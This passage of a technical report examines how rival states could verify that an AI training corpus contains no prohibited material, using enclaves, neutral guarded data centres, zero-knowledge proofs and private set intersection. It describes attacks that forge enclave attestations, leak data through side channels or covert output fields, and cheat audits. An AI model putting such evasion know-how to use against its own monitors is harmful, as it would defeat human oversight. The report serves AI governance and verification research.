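OpenMined compares this method with two older forms of access. An owner can bring auditors to the data, as the US government does in its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Researchers with a special sworn status enter without their own electronics, work at a secure computer and leave without their results, which staff review before releasing. The owner can instead build an interface that answers a fixed set of questions. Repeating those questions takes little work, but every new kind of question needs more engineering. With PySyft, the auditor can propose any question that can be written as a program, though the owner can still refuse it.

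The arrangement protects State A much better than State B. State A reads the program before it runs, including the hazard list if the program contains one. State A also chooses the data and reports the answer, and State B has no independent evidence that the program ran. OpenMined proposes enclaves when several parties have data to protect. PySyft then runs inside the enclave, and each party can veto any use of its own data.

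### What the trials tested

OpenMined tried remote execution on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. The project, which Bluemke and colleagues cite, was part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron announced the project in September 2022 as a partnership between New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter, according to the UK government's page on OpenMined. The first phase ended with audits of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the video site Dailymotion.

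LinkedIn let outside researchers remotely query about 70 million rows of data without seeing the underlying records. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. OpenDP, a project whose software added the noise needed for differential privacy, reports that LinkedIn's data managers also set privacy budgets, which cap how much the answers can reveal in total. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, the researchers found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where 10% of the videos received 75% of the recommendations. So an auditor can learn something useful from data it cannot read. But the setup kept only LinkedIn's information secret, and the data covered the systems' recommendations, not their training data.

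*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial in which each side kept its material secret from the other. OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic ran the pilot in 2024. The institute's side supplied test questions and Anthropic's side supplied a model. Both went into an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100. Each side could prototype the test on mock versions, and both had to approve the code. Only the researcher who started the test received the result, and the enclave then shut down and erased what remained.

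The pilot was a rehearsal that used only public material. The model was GPT-2, and the test set was five rows of a public biology dataset. The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, and how long that would take. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, explaining and approving the code.

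In 2026, two evaluators became the first to use the method on real secrets, testing Google DeepMind's commercial language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google wanted to hide the model's weights, and the evaluators wanted to hide their test prompts, since a developer who sees a test can train a model to pass it. AVERI, an institute for AI verification, used prompts that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. Their subjects included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial on 27 August. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts. Google also could not see the model's responses, according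 to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The published accounts give no scores for Gemini, but the trial established that a company and its evaluators would entrust real secrets to this kind of machine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in it. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the operating system, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore supplied the model, the machine and part of the evidence about what the machine was running. AVERI knowingly accepted these terms, but State B could hardly accept them from State A.

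A confidential version of MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI models, comes closer to hiding a corpus. MLCommons and Google Cloud launched it in August 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that it can test models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. The hidden dataset is large and sensitive, but developers use it to measure how well a model works rather than to search for forbidden records. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use PySyft for secure evaluations.

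A corpus search would be simpler than these trials in one respect, because the program could be short and entirely open. Neither state would have to accept code it couldn't inspect, like the code Google withheld. The difficulties would be the size of the data and the motives of the two sides.

### What a search of the whole corpus would need

Encrypting memory slows a computer down by less than 5%, according to the reports on the 2024 and 2026 trials. That figure comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia about its own H100, not from measurements made during the trials, and neither report gives a separate figure for ordinary processors. A text search may slow down more, because it spends much of its time moving data, which the machine has to encrypt on its way in and out of the enclave.

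Even if the enclave halved the speed of every step, one server could still finish an exact search of State A's 50 terabytes within a few days. That much text is about 12.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure training text, at roughly four characters each. Uploading it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 11 hours. At 1 gigabyte a second, a single processor core could hash all the documents in about 14 hours, and 32 cores could do it in under half an hour if the disks supplied data fast enough. The corpus would not fit in an ordinary server's memory, so the program would have to read it in pieces from an encrypted disk.

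Having a language model read the corpus would take far more computation. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 2 × 10²³ for the whole corpus. If each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 1,000 of them would need about six days, and a 5% loss of speed would add seven hours. A state could afford that, but the 2026 trial used a single H100, and Trask and colleagues list large clusters of protected GPUs as future work. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between GPUs in such clusters could leak information.

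Protected machines already work at scale for other purposes. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a service on Google's cloud that uses Nvidia GPUs and Intel's TDX to answer AI requests from users around the world. Computing capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for State A and State B. Trask and colleagues think the bottleneck has already moved from computing to legal agreements and code review, even though their partners were on good terms.

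### When the host is the adversary

Enclaves are meant to protect data from the company that runs the machine, even if that company controls the software, but not if it tampers with the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the design depends on the physical host refraining from invasive attacks. Researchers who build on enclaves usually accept the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, treats all physical attacks as out of scope, including swapping one GPU for another.

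Academic teams have shown that such attacks can be cheap. In 2025, a team at KU Leuven extracted data from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros and needed only limited access to the motherboard. That October, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that worked against newer Intel and AMD machines. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

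*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) goes further, with an attack that uses parts costing $159. The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine once and does the rest in software. The attack affects both Intel and AMD machines. On Intel's TDX, it can forge an attestation, so that a machine running a doctored program presents a valid report for the agreed one. The paper lists three ways an attacker might get access: through an insider at the data centre, by tampering with the machine during delivery, or through government compulsion.

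Chip makers mostly reply that they never claimed to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company's notice about TEE.fail, announces no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another report. Intel (2025) also maintained its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, Intel said its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection" against attackers with physical access. The makers do sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for one such attack.

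A hostile host can sometimes attack an enclave without touching the hardware. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of AMD's protected machines and can forge their attestations. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two more attacks against AMD. Researchers also found that a host can infer some of what happens inside Intel's enclaves from how programs use shared parts of the chip. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that careful programming can prevent this. A search program would need that care because it may behave differently when it finds a match, and State A could learn from the difference which documents were on State B's list.

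Chip makers can repair many software flaws, and a verifier can reject any enclave whose firmware is older than an agreed version. But intelligence agencies also look for these flaws and have no reason to publish them. They also have laboratories and unlimited time with any machine in their own country. A state that broke into an enclave to pass an audit would risk only being caught, whereas a cloud company that broke into its customers' enclaves would risk lawsuits and the loss of its business. A forged attestation is designed to look like a real one, so the state might not be caught.

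If State A hosts the machine and can defeat the enclave, it can read State B's 50,000 passages. It can also run a program that always prints "no" and send State B a report containing the expected hashes. State B would then have revealed its hazard list and learned nothing. If State B hosts the machine instead, it has little reason to fake a reassuring answer, but if it can defeat the enclave, it could copy State A's 10 billion documents or invent a violation. Running the query once in each country would expose a false answer, since the two results would differ, but it would also put both states' secrets at risk.

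Moving the machine to a third country avoids a hostile host, but requires finding a trustworthy one. The remaining option is for both states to guard the machine together. They would have to start before it reached the building, because an attacker could tamper with the hardware during delivery.

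## A neutral data centre that both sides inspect

A neutral data centre is a computing site under neutral control that both prover and verifier have inspected and continue to monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds its main plan for checking AI agreements between rivals around such a site. A third country or an international body would run it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both states agreed. Guarding the site jointly addresses the main weakness of enclaves, because an attacker with a $159 device would still need physical access to the machine. Nobody appears to have built such a site or published an estimate of its cost.

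### From the training site to the neutral site

The plan uses two data centres. State A trains its model in one, on its own territory and machines. The other is on neutral ground and is used only for checking. Inspectors from both states examine both buildings before any work starts.

As State A's 10 billion documents enter the training site, equipment there computes commitments to them, to the training code and to the model's checkpoints, and sends the commitments to State B. The equipment could be the AI chips' enclave features, which sign a record of what the chips ran, or separate devices on the network cables that hash everything passing through. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

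After training, State A encrypts a copy of the corpus and the training record and sends it to the neutral site. State B sends its 50,000 passages, also encrypted. An enclave at the site checks State A's files against the hashes from the training site and, if they match, runs the agreed search. Both states learn the result, and the neutral site deletes everything it received. The original corpus and hazard list stay in their home states throughout.

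State A also has to reveal the keys that encrypted the traffic inside its training site, because otherwise nobody could connect the hashed traffic to readable documents. It should not hand over the permanent keys inside its chips, which protect all its other work, so Harack and colleagues recommend using a fresh key for each job.

The plan would partly solve the problem of undeclared data in an ordinary deposit. If State A slipped a million prohibited documents into the training site, the network devices would hash them along with everything else, and State A would later have to produce a file to match each hash. Cankaya and colleagues' hashing device works in a similar way. An auditor later picks hashes, and the operator must send the original data to a privacy-preserving facility. Cankaya and colleagues leave open how to judge whether that data obeys the rules, and the neutral site would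 make that judgement.

Some ways of cheating remain. The hashes cover only buildings that have the devices, so they give no evidence about a model trained elsewhere. State A could also disguise prohibited documents, for example as a scrambled archive labelled as software. The search program would miss them unless the agreement banned files that the program cannot interpret. Harack and colleagues also say that their scheme cannot, on its own, cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet. A model that browsed the web during training could take in forbidden pages that were never in any corpus.

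The check could also come before training. In a variant that Harack and colleagues call greenlighting, State A submits its corpus and code, and its chips stay locked until the neutral site approves both. A check after training is simpler to arrange, but by then State A may already have a model trained on the prohibited passages.

### Inspecting the building and the chips

Inspection is the most mature part of the plan. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international agreement to halt or limit AI development.) START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, offers a precedent. Inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to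 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now. But it cites an earlier assessment that the strictest inspections, which combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

Inspectors would first compare the rooms, machines and cables with the agreed plans. They would then seal the equipment so that opening it leaves a mark, and install cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors around it. Later they would return at random times, whenever either state raised a suspicion, and whenever somebody needed to change the hardware. Most of these measures reveal nothing about the data, but power meters are an exception. Harack and colleagues warn that taking 1,000 readings a second from an AI chip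 can leak data even from a working enclave, though power totals for many machines do not carry the same danger.

The inspectors could not examine the inside of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring these chips from the factory onwards, or using older, simpler chips that both states can examine or make together. Older chips are too slow to train large models, but they might be fast enough to search a corpus. If they took ten times as long as a modern server, an exact search of State A's 50 terabytes would take weeks instead of days, though splitting the work across several machines could shorten it.

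A language model would still need about 1,000 modern chips to read every document within a week. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100. At that price, the chips would cost $30 million, not counting the building, the guards and the inspectors.

A MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026), describes a design meant to work without chips that both states trust. The design separates the fast computers from small devices that hash data, compare results and control what leaves. Each state would trust only its own small devices. Several small devices of different designs would repeat the same computations as a further defence against cheating and leaks. This too is a proposal, and MIRI published it partly to find out whether other researchers agree.

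### Four kinds of digital perimeter

Both buildings need a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross undetected. Harack and colleagues describe four ways to make one.

An *air gap* cuts every connection to the outside. State A's corpus would arrive on a few encrypted disks, and the keys would travel separately. State A can also encrypt those keys so that only one particular machine at the site can use them, so a thief who stole both shipments couldn't read the data. Radio waves, sound and employees can all carry data out, so an air gap requires more than unplugging a cable.

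*Network verification* keeps the site connected but hashes all traffic at the gateway. The site could also hash traffic around each group of machines, so that a smuggler would have to fool two layers of equipment. The hashes would reveal a leak but not prevent it. That may be enough for a rule against secretly copying a model, but it would be of little use to State A if its intelligence reports had already leaked.

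A *cryptographic boundary* uses one key from each state to encrypt everything that leaves the data centre. Anyone who copies a file needs both states' help to read it. The audit's result would be encrypted too, so State A could refuse to unlock an answer it disliked. The two states would need a separate route for the final "yes" or "no".

The *combination* uses both hashing and double encryption, so the states can detect copying and whoever makes a copy cannot use it. A program could still hide information in output that both states allow, such as the last digits of a timestamp. Harack and colleagues conclude that no perimeter is sufficient alone.

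For a corpus audit, an air gap with encrypted deliveries looks like the best choice, because the data arrives once, a single short answer leaves, and nobody needs that answer within seconds. Harack and colleagues also think that a site used only for verification could be largely or fully air-gapped.

### Watching a sealed site

An air gap makes the site harder to monitor. State B wants continuous evidence that nobody is tampering with the machines, but a cable that carries camera footage out could also carry documents. If the cameras have no outside connection either, each state needs a way to tell whether somebody has tampered with them. Harack and colleagues raise this problem but do not solve it.

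A slower connection limits how much data can leak. If each of State B's passages is a kilobyte long, the hazard list is 50 megabytes. A video link running at 4 megabits a second could carry it out in 100 seconds, whereas a link limited to one bit a minute would need about 760 years. But the slow link could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four hours, and a spy who had copied the encrypted disks on their way to the site might need only that key to read them.

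A safer design would send only a signal that both states can predict, such as a fixed "all well" code every minute. If the content and timing never vary, the signal carries no information until it stops. Guards from both states could review the camera footage inside the building. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for ordinary AI data centres, with tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The audit result could be sent out by very simple means. Harack and colleagues mention flags that observers could see from far outside, for a version of the audit with human assessors.

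RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more confident about the engineering. It proposes sites with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them today. RAND accepts that fixed software, few connections and restricted access would make these sites unsuitable for most work, but an audit site could operate under all three limits. However, RAND designed its sites to protect models and the data that users send them, and a site shared by rivals also has to admit inspectors from both. Harack and colleagues say that this makes an already unsolved security problem harder.

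### Trusted clusters

Baker and colleagues propose a smaller facility called a *trusted cluster*. Each state would do the job that protects its own interest, so the two would not both have to vouch for everything. State B would supply, guard and operate the computers, so it could believe the result. State A would control the outer room and everything that left it. It could block radio signals with a metal enclosure, search employees for storage devices on their way out, and supervise what the operators do and see on their screens.

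This division removes part of the chip problem. State A does not have to trust State B's computers as long as it can stop them from communicating, and State B does not have to trust hardware from State A. The danger shifts to staff, because State B's operators would work beside State A's secrets and State A's supervisors beside the hazard list. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribery could defeat these precautions, but point out that State A already runs that risk in its own data centres. A neutral site would still help, because a host that is also a party to the audit could seize the other side's data.

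The two reports start from different assumptions and disagree about how much is ready.

| | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | States use AI for military and intelligence work, can spread training over many small sites, and may have to prove compliance even so | Rules apply only to work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, and states are determined to hide violations |
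| Ready now | Enclaves on recent AI chips, cryptographic commitments and methods of inspection | Whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees and national intelligence |
| Unsolved | Security against the most capable states, and monitoring that does not itself leak | Building the trusted clusters, and making AI chips secure enough to rely on |

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. They say construction of a neutral site could begin immediately, but acknowledge that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one that is secure enough, which they call a major crux for the field. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect that states will be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially.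 They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security technologies.

Lawfare is more hopeful and describes privacy-preserving verification of AI as already possible, citing the pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. But that pilot did not test a data centre that two rivals guard together, which both reports treat as the part still missing.

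### Seizure, withdrawal and repair

*The host seizes the site.* Rival states already guard embassies on each other's soil, but a host government can always take a building by force. Seizing an empty audit site would give it little except computers, but during an audit the machines would hold both states' secrets, and the host's laboratories could attack the enclaves without time pressure. Harack and colleagues therefore expect each state to want the right to wipe or even destroy every device with memory, without asking the other. If the disks are encrypted, destroying the keys is enough to make the disks unreadable, unless someone has already copied the keys.

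A government cannot send a wipe command through an air gap, so either its guards must trigger the wipe before soldiers reach them, or the machines must wipe themselves when the power fails or a door opens. An automatic trigger protects the secrets better, but it lets anyone stop an audit by cutting a power cable. That risk seems acceptable because both states still have their original data and State B still has the commitments, so they would lose only the time needed to repeat the audit elsewhere.

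The right to wipe also lets a side block an audit, as does the power to switch off an enclave. The agreement should require the audit to be repeated within days of a wipe and treat a second unexplained wipe as a failed audit.

Either state might withdraw during an audit. If State A withdraws, it can wipe the machines, and State B keeps a set of hashes but learns nothing about the corpus. The danger to State A is greater if State B withdraws, because State B's guards are still beside the machines that hold the corpus. The agreement would have to require that the corpus be deleted before either state leaves, and allow either state to start the deletion.

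These rules make withdrawal safe but don't discourage it, because a small audit site holds nothing that State A would miss. Harack and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement in which states move much of their AI computing into neutral data centres, so that a state that leaves the agreement loses those machines. Greenlighting would also give State A more reason to stay, because its training chips would remain locked until the audit finished. But those chips are in State A's own country, where its engineers would have unlimited time to break the locks.

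*Hardware needs repair.* AI chips fail often, and any spare part could contain a hidden device. The two states can't take turns testing the part, because whichever has it last could tamper with it after the other's test. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides test hardware together, with an inspector from the verifier present at each repair. They leave open how much this would slow down a working data centre.

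An audit site is easier to maintain than a data centre that runs all year. The two states could install spare machines at the start, switch off any that failed, and delay repairs until they had wiped the data. They could then destroy any broken disks with both sides present instead of returning them to the manufacturer. An exact search on a few servers could easily work this way. A six-day run on 1,000 chips would need more spares, and software that keeps running when a chip fails.

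### Whether several sites would weaken the host

A country with the only neutral site could threaten to close it unless the two states gave it something. Harack and colleagues answer that having several sites in different countries would remove this leverage, and that providing neutral computers gives a host little power anyway. Their argument is convincing on closure, because State A's corpus fits on a few disks, State B's list is far smaller, and no site would hold the only copy of anything. If one host closed its site, the audit could move within days, as long as inspectors had already approved another building and kept it under guard.

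Each additional site that receives the corpus is another place where it could be stolen. If each audit carried a 2% risk of a leak, running it in three countries would raise the risk to almost 6%. But using more sites would also make a false answer harder to arrange. Harack and colleagues illustrate this with two independent checks, where a cheat has a 20% chance of defeating one and a 5% chance of defeating the other, but only a 1% chance of defeating both. Three sites with the same chips and software are not independent, however, because one undisclosed flaw could defeat them all.

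The two states could get most of the benefit by preparing several sites and using one at a time. They could pick the site at random shortly before each audit, which would give a host little time to prepare an attack. They could repeat the search in a second country only if one of them disputed the result. They would have to pay for guards and inspections at buildings that stood empty most of the year.

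## Cryptographic audits that need no custodian

The two states would not need a guarded building if State A could prove, from its own computers, that its corpus contains nothing on State B's list. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) claim that two sides often cannot find a third party they both trust. That party would have to see the developer's trade secrets, understand AI training in depth and protect what it saw from theft. Their system, ZkAudit, instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. The prover publishes each proof once, and anybody can check it.

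Researchers have tried these proofs on small image models and, more recently, on parts of what large language models do. Nobody appears to have used them to audit a language model's whole training corpus.

### How a proof can hide what it proves

The prover first breaks the computation into small steps and writes them as rows of numbers. Every row must satisfy a few agreed equations. ZkAudit's treatment of division is a simple example. These proofs can add and multiply but not divide. To show that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover uses the equation

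2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*,

where *r* must be at least 0 and less than 2*c*. If State A divides 17 by 5 and gives the answer 3, then *r* is 9, which is below the limit of 10. If State A gives the answer 4, *r* would have to be −1, and the check fails.

A dishonest prover might alter one row among millions, so checking a few rows is not enough. The prover therefore encodes all the rows as polynomials, curves like the one that hides the key in Shamir's scheme, and commits to them. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is one million and the verifier picks a random point from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, a false polynomial has less than one chance in 2²³⁶ of agreeing with the correct one there. A few random checks can therefore cover the whole computation. The prover also mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so the values it discloses at those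 points reveal nothing about the rows.

### ZkAudit's two stages

In the first stage, the developer proves that the model came from the committed data. It publishes a commitment to each training example, and a public source of random numbers then sets the order in which they are used. For each batch, the developer proves that it ran the model on those examples, measured the errors and updated the weights correctly. The chain of proofs begins with random weights or a public model and ends with a commitment to the finished weights. State A could not add undeclared documents during training, because the proofs account for every change to the model.

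In the second stage, the verifier proposes an audit function *F*(data, weights) for the developer to run. The function can be any program that takes the committed data and weights and returns a result. For example, State B's function might return "yes" if any document contains a listed passage. State A runs the function and publishes the result, with a proof that it ran on the same data and weights as in the first stage. State A can refuse to run a function, and it should if the function would return the documents themselves.

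Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. They also ran a copyright audit on 1,020 photographs of flowers, proving that none was too similar to a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image.

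At that price, auditing State A's 10 billion documents would cost about $1 billion. This figure is only illustrative, because the price is for checking photographs for one picture, while State B would be checking documents for 50,000 passages. The price also leaves out the proof of training, which would cost far more for a large language model. But the price dates from 2024, and proving has since become much cheaper.

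ZkAudit has two other limits that would matter to states. It reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and it does not protect against manipulation of the training data itself.

### What proofs cost in 2025 and 2026

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the systems that researchers have since built for language models. Most prove inference, meaning that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular text. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cover a light form of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model predicts texts that an auditor has chosen, but does not cover the training process. FlashProve (2026) is the fastest inference prover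 that Song knows of (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026).

| System | What the prover shows | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training step on one image, in a small image model | 47.5 to 328 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | A model with 13 billion parameters read 2,048 tokens | About 13 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
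| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | How well a model with 13 billion parameters predicts 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the main components |
| FlashProve (2026) | A language model read a prompt | 71 to 93 times as long as reading it |

The tests used different hardware and levels of precision, so the rows are not directly comparable. *Sable* (2026) adjusts for model size and text length. On that measure, zkLLM needs 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, and FlashProve needs 0.56, a fall of about 98% in two years, though part of it comes from faster chips.

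FlashProve's rate gives a better estimate for State A than the flower photographs do. Suppose the audit function is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reads all 12.5 trillion tokens and flags prohibited content. Reading the tokens would take 1,000 H100 chips about six days, and proving that the model had read them would take the same chips about 21 months if FlashProve's rate held for a model of this size. At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, the proof would cost about $31 million. A state could pay that, and could shorten the wait by using more chips.

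Random sampling would greatly reduce the computation needed. Proving that the model was run on 3 million documents, enough for a 95% chance of catching a violation that occurs in one in a million documents, would take 100 H100s about two days. State A would not have to show the sampled documents to anyone, which removes the main objection to large samples. The limits of sampling would remain, and State A would know which model was used to check its documents and could study that model's mistakes.

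Proving the training is much harder. Liang and colleagues say it takes too much computation to be practical for language models. They cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with only 10 million parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a VeriLoRA fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving a 90-day training run would take the same computers almost 250 years.

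Much of the overhead arises because AI chips are built for different arithmetic than cryptographic proofs need. The chips get their speed from approximate arithmetic on short numbers, typically 8 or 16 bits long. Proofs need exact arithmetic, often on 256-bit numbers, and multiplying two numbers that long takes many smaller multiplications. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues put the memory used across all layers at 2.9 terabytes for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model.

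Because the proofs require exact arithmetic, most of them cover a version of the model with all its numbers rounded to a fixed precision. Song points out that the rounded version and the real model can give different outputs, especially on long texts. His system checks random parts of the real computation, but its default settings would accept a response even if just under half of the computation was wrong. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves customers a cheaper model, but it would be useless for finding 10,000 prohibited documents among 10 billion.

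Companies do not offer these proofs yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined had turned zero-knowledge proofs of inference into a product.

### The nearest things to a corpus audit

Akgül and colleagues come closest to what State B wants. Their prover commits to a dataset and the source and licence of its contents, then proves that fine-tuning stayed within a quota for each source. An agreement could set the quota for a forbidden source to zero. But the proof relies on the labels, so a prohibited document labelled as a cookery blog would pass. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a related way to prove that a model was trained on a particular authenticated dataset without revealing its contents. Whoever authenticates the dataset would then have to check it for prohibited documents, presumably by reading it.

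Liang and colleagues' method could test the model for traces of individual passages. Models tend to predict text unusually well if they have memorised it, so State B could ask State A to prove how well its model predicts each of the 50,000 passages. This would take one graphics processor about 76 days, at 131 seconds per passage. However, good prediction would only suggest that the model was trained on a passage, since it may have learned the same material from another source. The test passages are also public inputs to the proof, so State A would receive the whole hazard list.

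*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to audit the training of the largest models, but nobody has built it. Before training, the developer would commit to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results. An auditor would then pick random steps, which the developer would repeat on its own machines, proving that the results match the hashes.

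They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. They cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving everything would multiply the cost by about 500,000. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so it could not check Moonshot's claim about that stage. It also needs an independent record of the traffic between the developer's machines, ideally from a device the auditor owns and installs. State A would have to let State B's equipment into its data centre, which is part of what a purely cryptographic audit was meant to avoid.

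### Comparing two secret lists

ZkAudit hides the corpus but not the audit function. State A runs that function itself, so it would see any passages the function contains. Hiding both sides' data requires secure multi-party computation.

The usual method splits every number into random-looking shares. Suppose State A holds the number 7 and State B holds 5. State A splits its 7 into 30 and −23, keeps the 30 and sends the −23 to State B. State B splits its 5 into −11 and 16, sends the −11 to State A and keeps the 16. State A adds the two shares it holds and gets 19, and State B gets −7. Neither total reveals the sum alone, but together they make 12. In a real audit the states would not reveal this sum, because it would give away both inputs. They would keep computing with the shares and combine them only to get the final "yes" or "no".

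Each side can add shares without contacting the other, but multiplying them requires an exchange of messages, so a long computation produces enormous traffic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training a small eight-layer image model this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication if the protocol must withstand cheating. That is 100 times the size of State A's corpus, and they put the cloud provider's charges for it at $450,000. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers have also used the method to run language models, but only for individual requests, not for reading trillions of tokens.

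State B's question requires a simpler computation than a language model does, because it only involves comparing two lists. *Private set intersection* is a form of multi-party computation designed for this. The parties learn which entries appear on both lists and how long the lists are, but nothing else.

One classic version relies on the fact that raising a number to the power *a* and then to the power *b* gives the same result in either order. Both states work with remainders after division by a large prime number. With a prime of 23, it works like this:

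1. A document in State A's corpus has the hash 5. State A raises it to a secret power, 3, and sends the remainder, 10.
2. State B raises the 10 to its own secret power, 7, and gets 14.
3. State B has the same text on its hazard list, so it also starts from 5. It raises this to the power 7 and sends the remainder, 17.
4. State A raises the 17 to the power 3 and returns the result, which is again 14.

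State B sees 14 twice and knows that this passage is in the corpus. With a prime of realistic size, neither state can recover the other's texts from the numbers it receives. State A shuffles its list first, so State B cannot tell which document matched. State A could also shuffle the numbers it returns in the last step. State B would then learn only how many passages matched.

This is much safer than swapping ordinary hashes, because neither state can test a guess without the other's help. Each side could still cheat. State A could leave documents out of its list, or return meaningless numbers that match nothing. State B could detect meaningless numbers by including a few public texts that are certain to be in the corpus, since State A could not tell them from the rest. Detecting omitted documents would require a proof that the list came from the committed corpus.

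State B could still fill its list with State A's secrets instead of hazards, though limiting the list to 50,000 entries would reduce the damage. An examiner who approved the list beforehand would prevent more of the damage but would have to read the list, so the states would again need a third party they both trust.

### SecureDNA

A system already in use in biology checks data against a hazard list while keeping both secret. Companies that make DNA to order need to refuse requests for dangerous sequences, but their customers want to keep orders secret, and publishing a full list of hazards could help someone cause harm. SecureDNA, which a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, compares orders with the list without showing either side the other's data. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the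 design.

Software at the company cuts each order into short overlapping pieces. SecureDNA protects these with a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An ordinary hash would let someone work out the pieces by guessing. SecureDNA keeps the key away from both the company and the hazard database.

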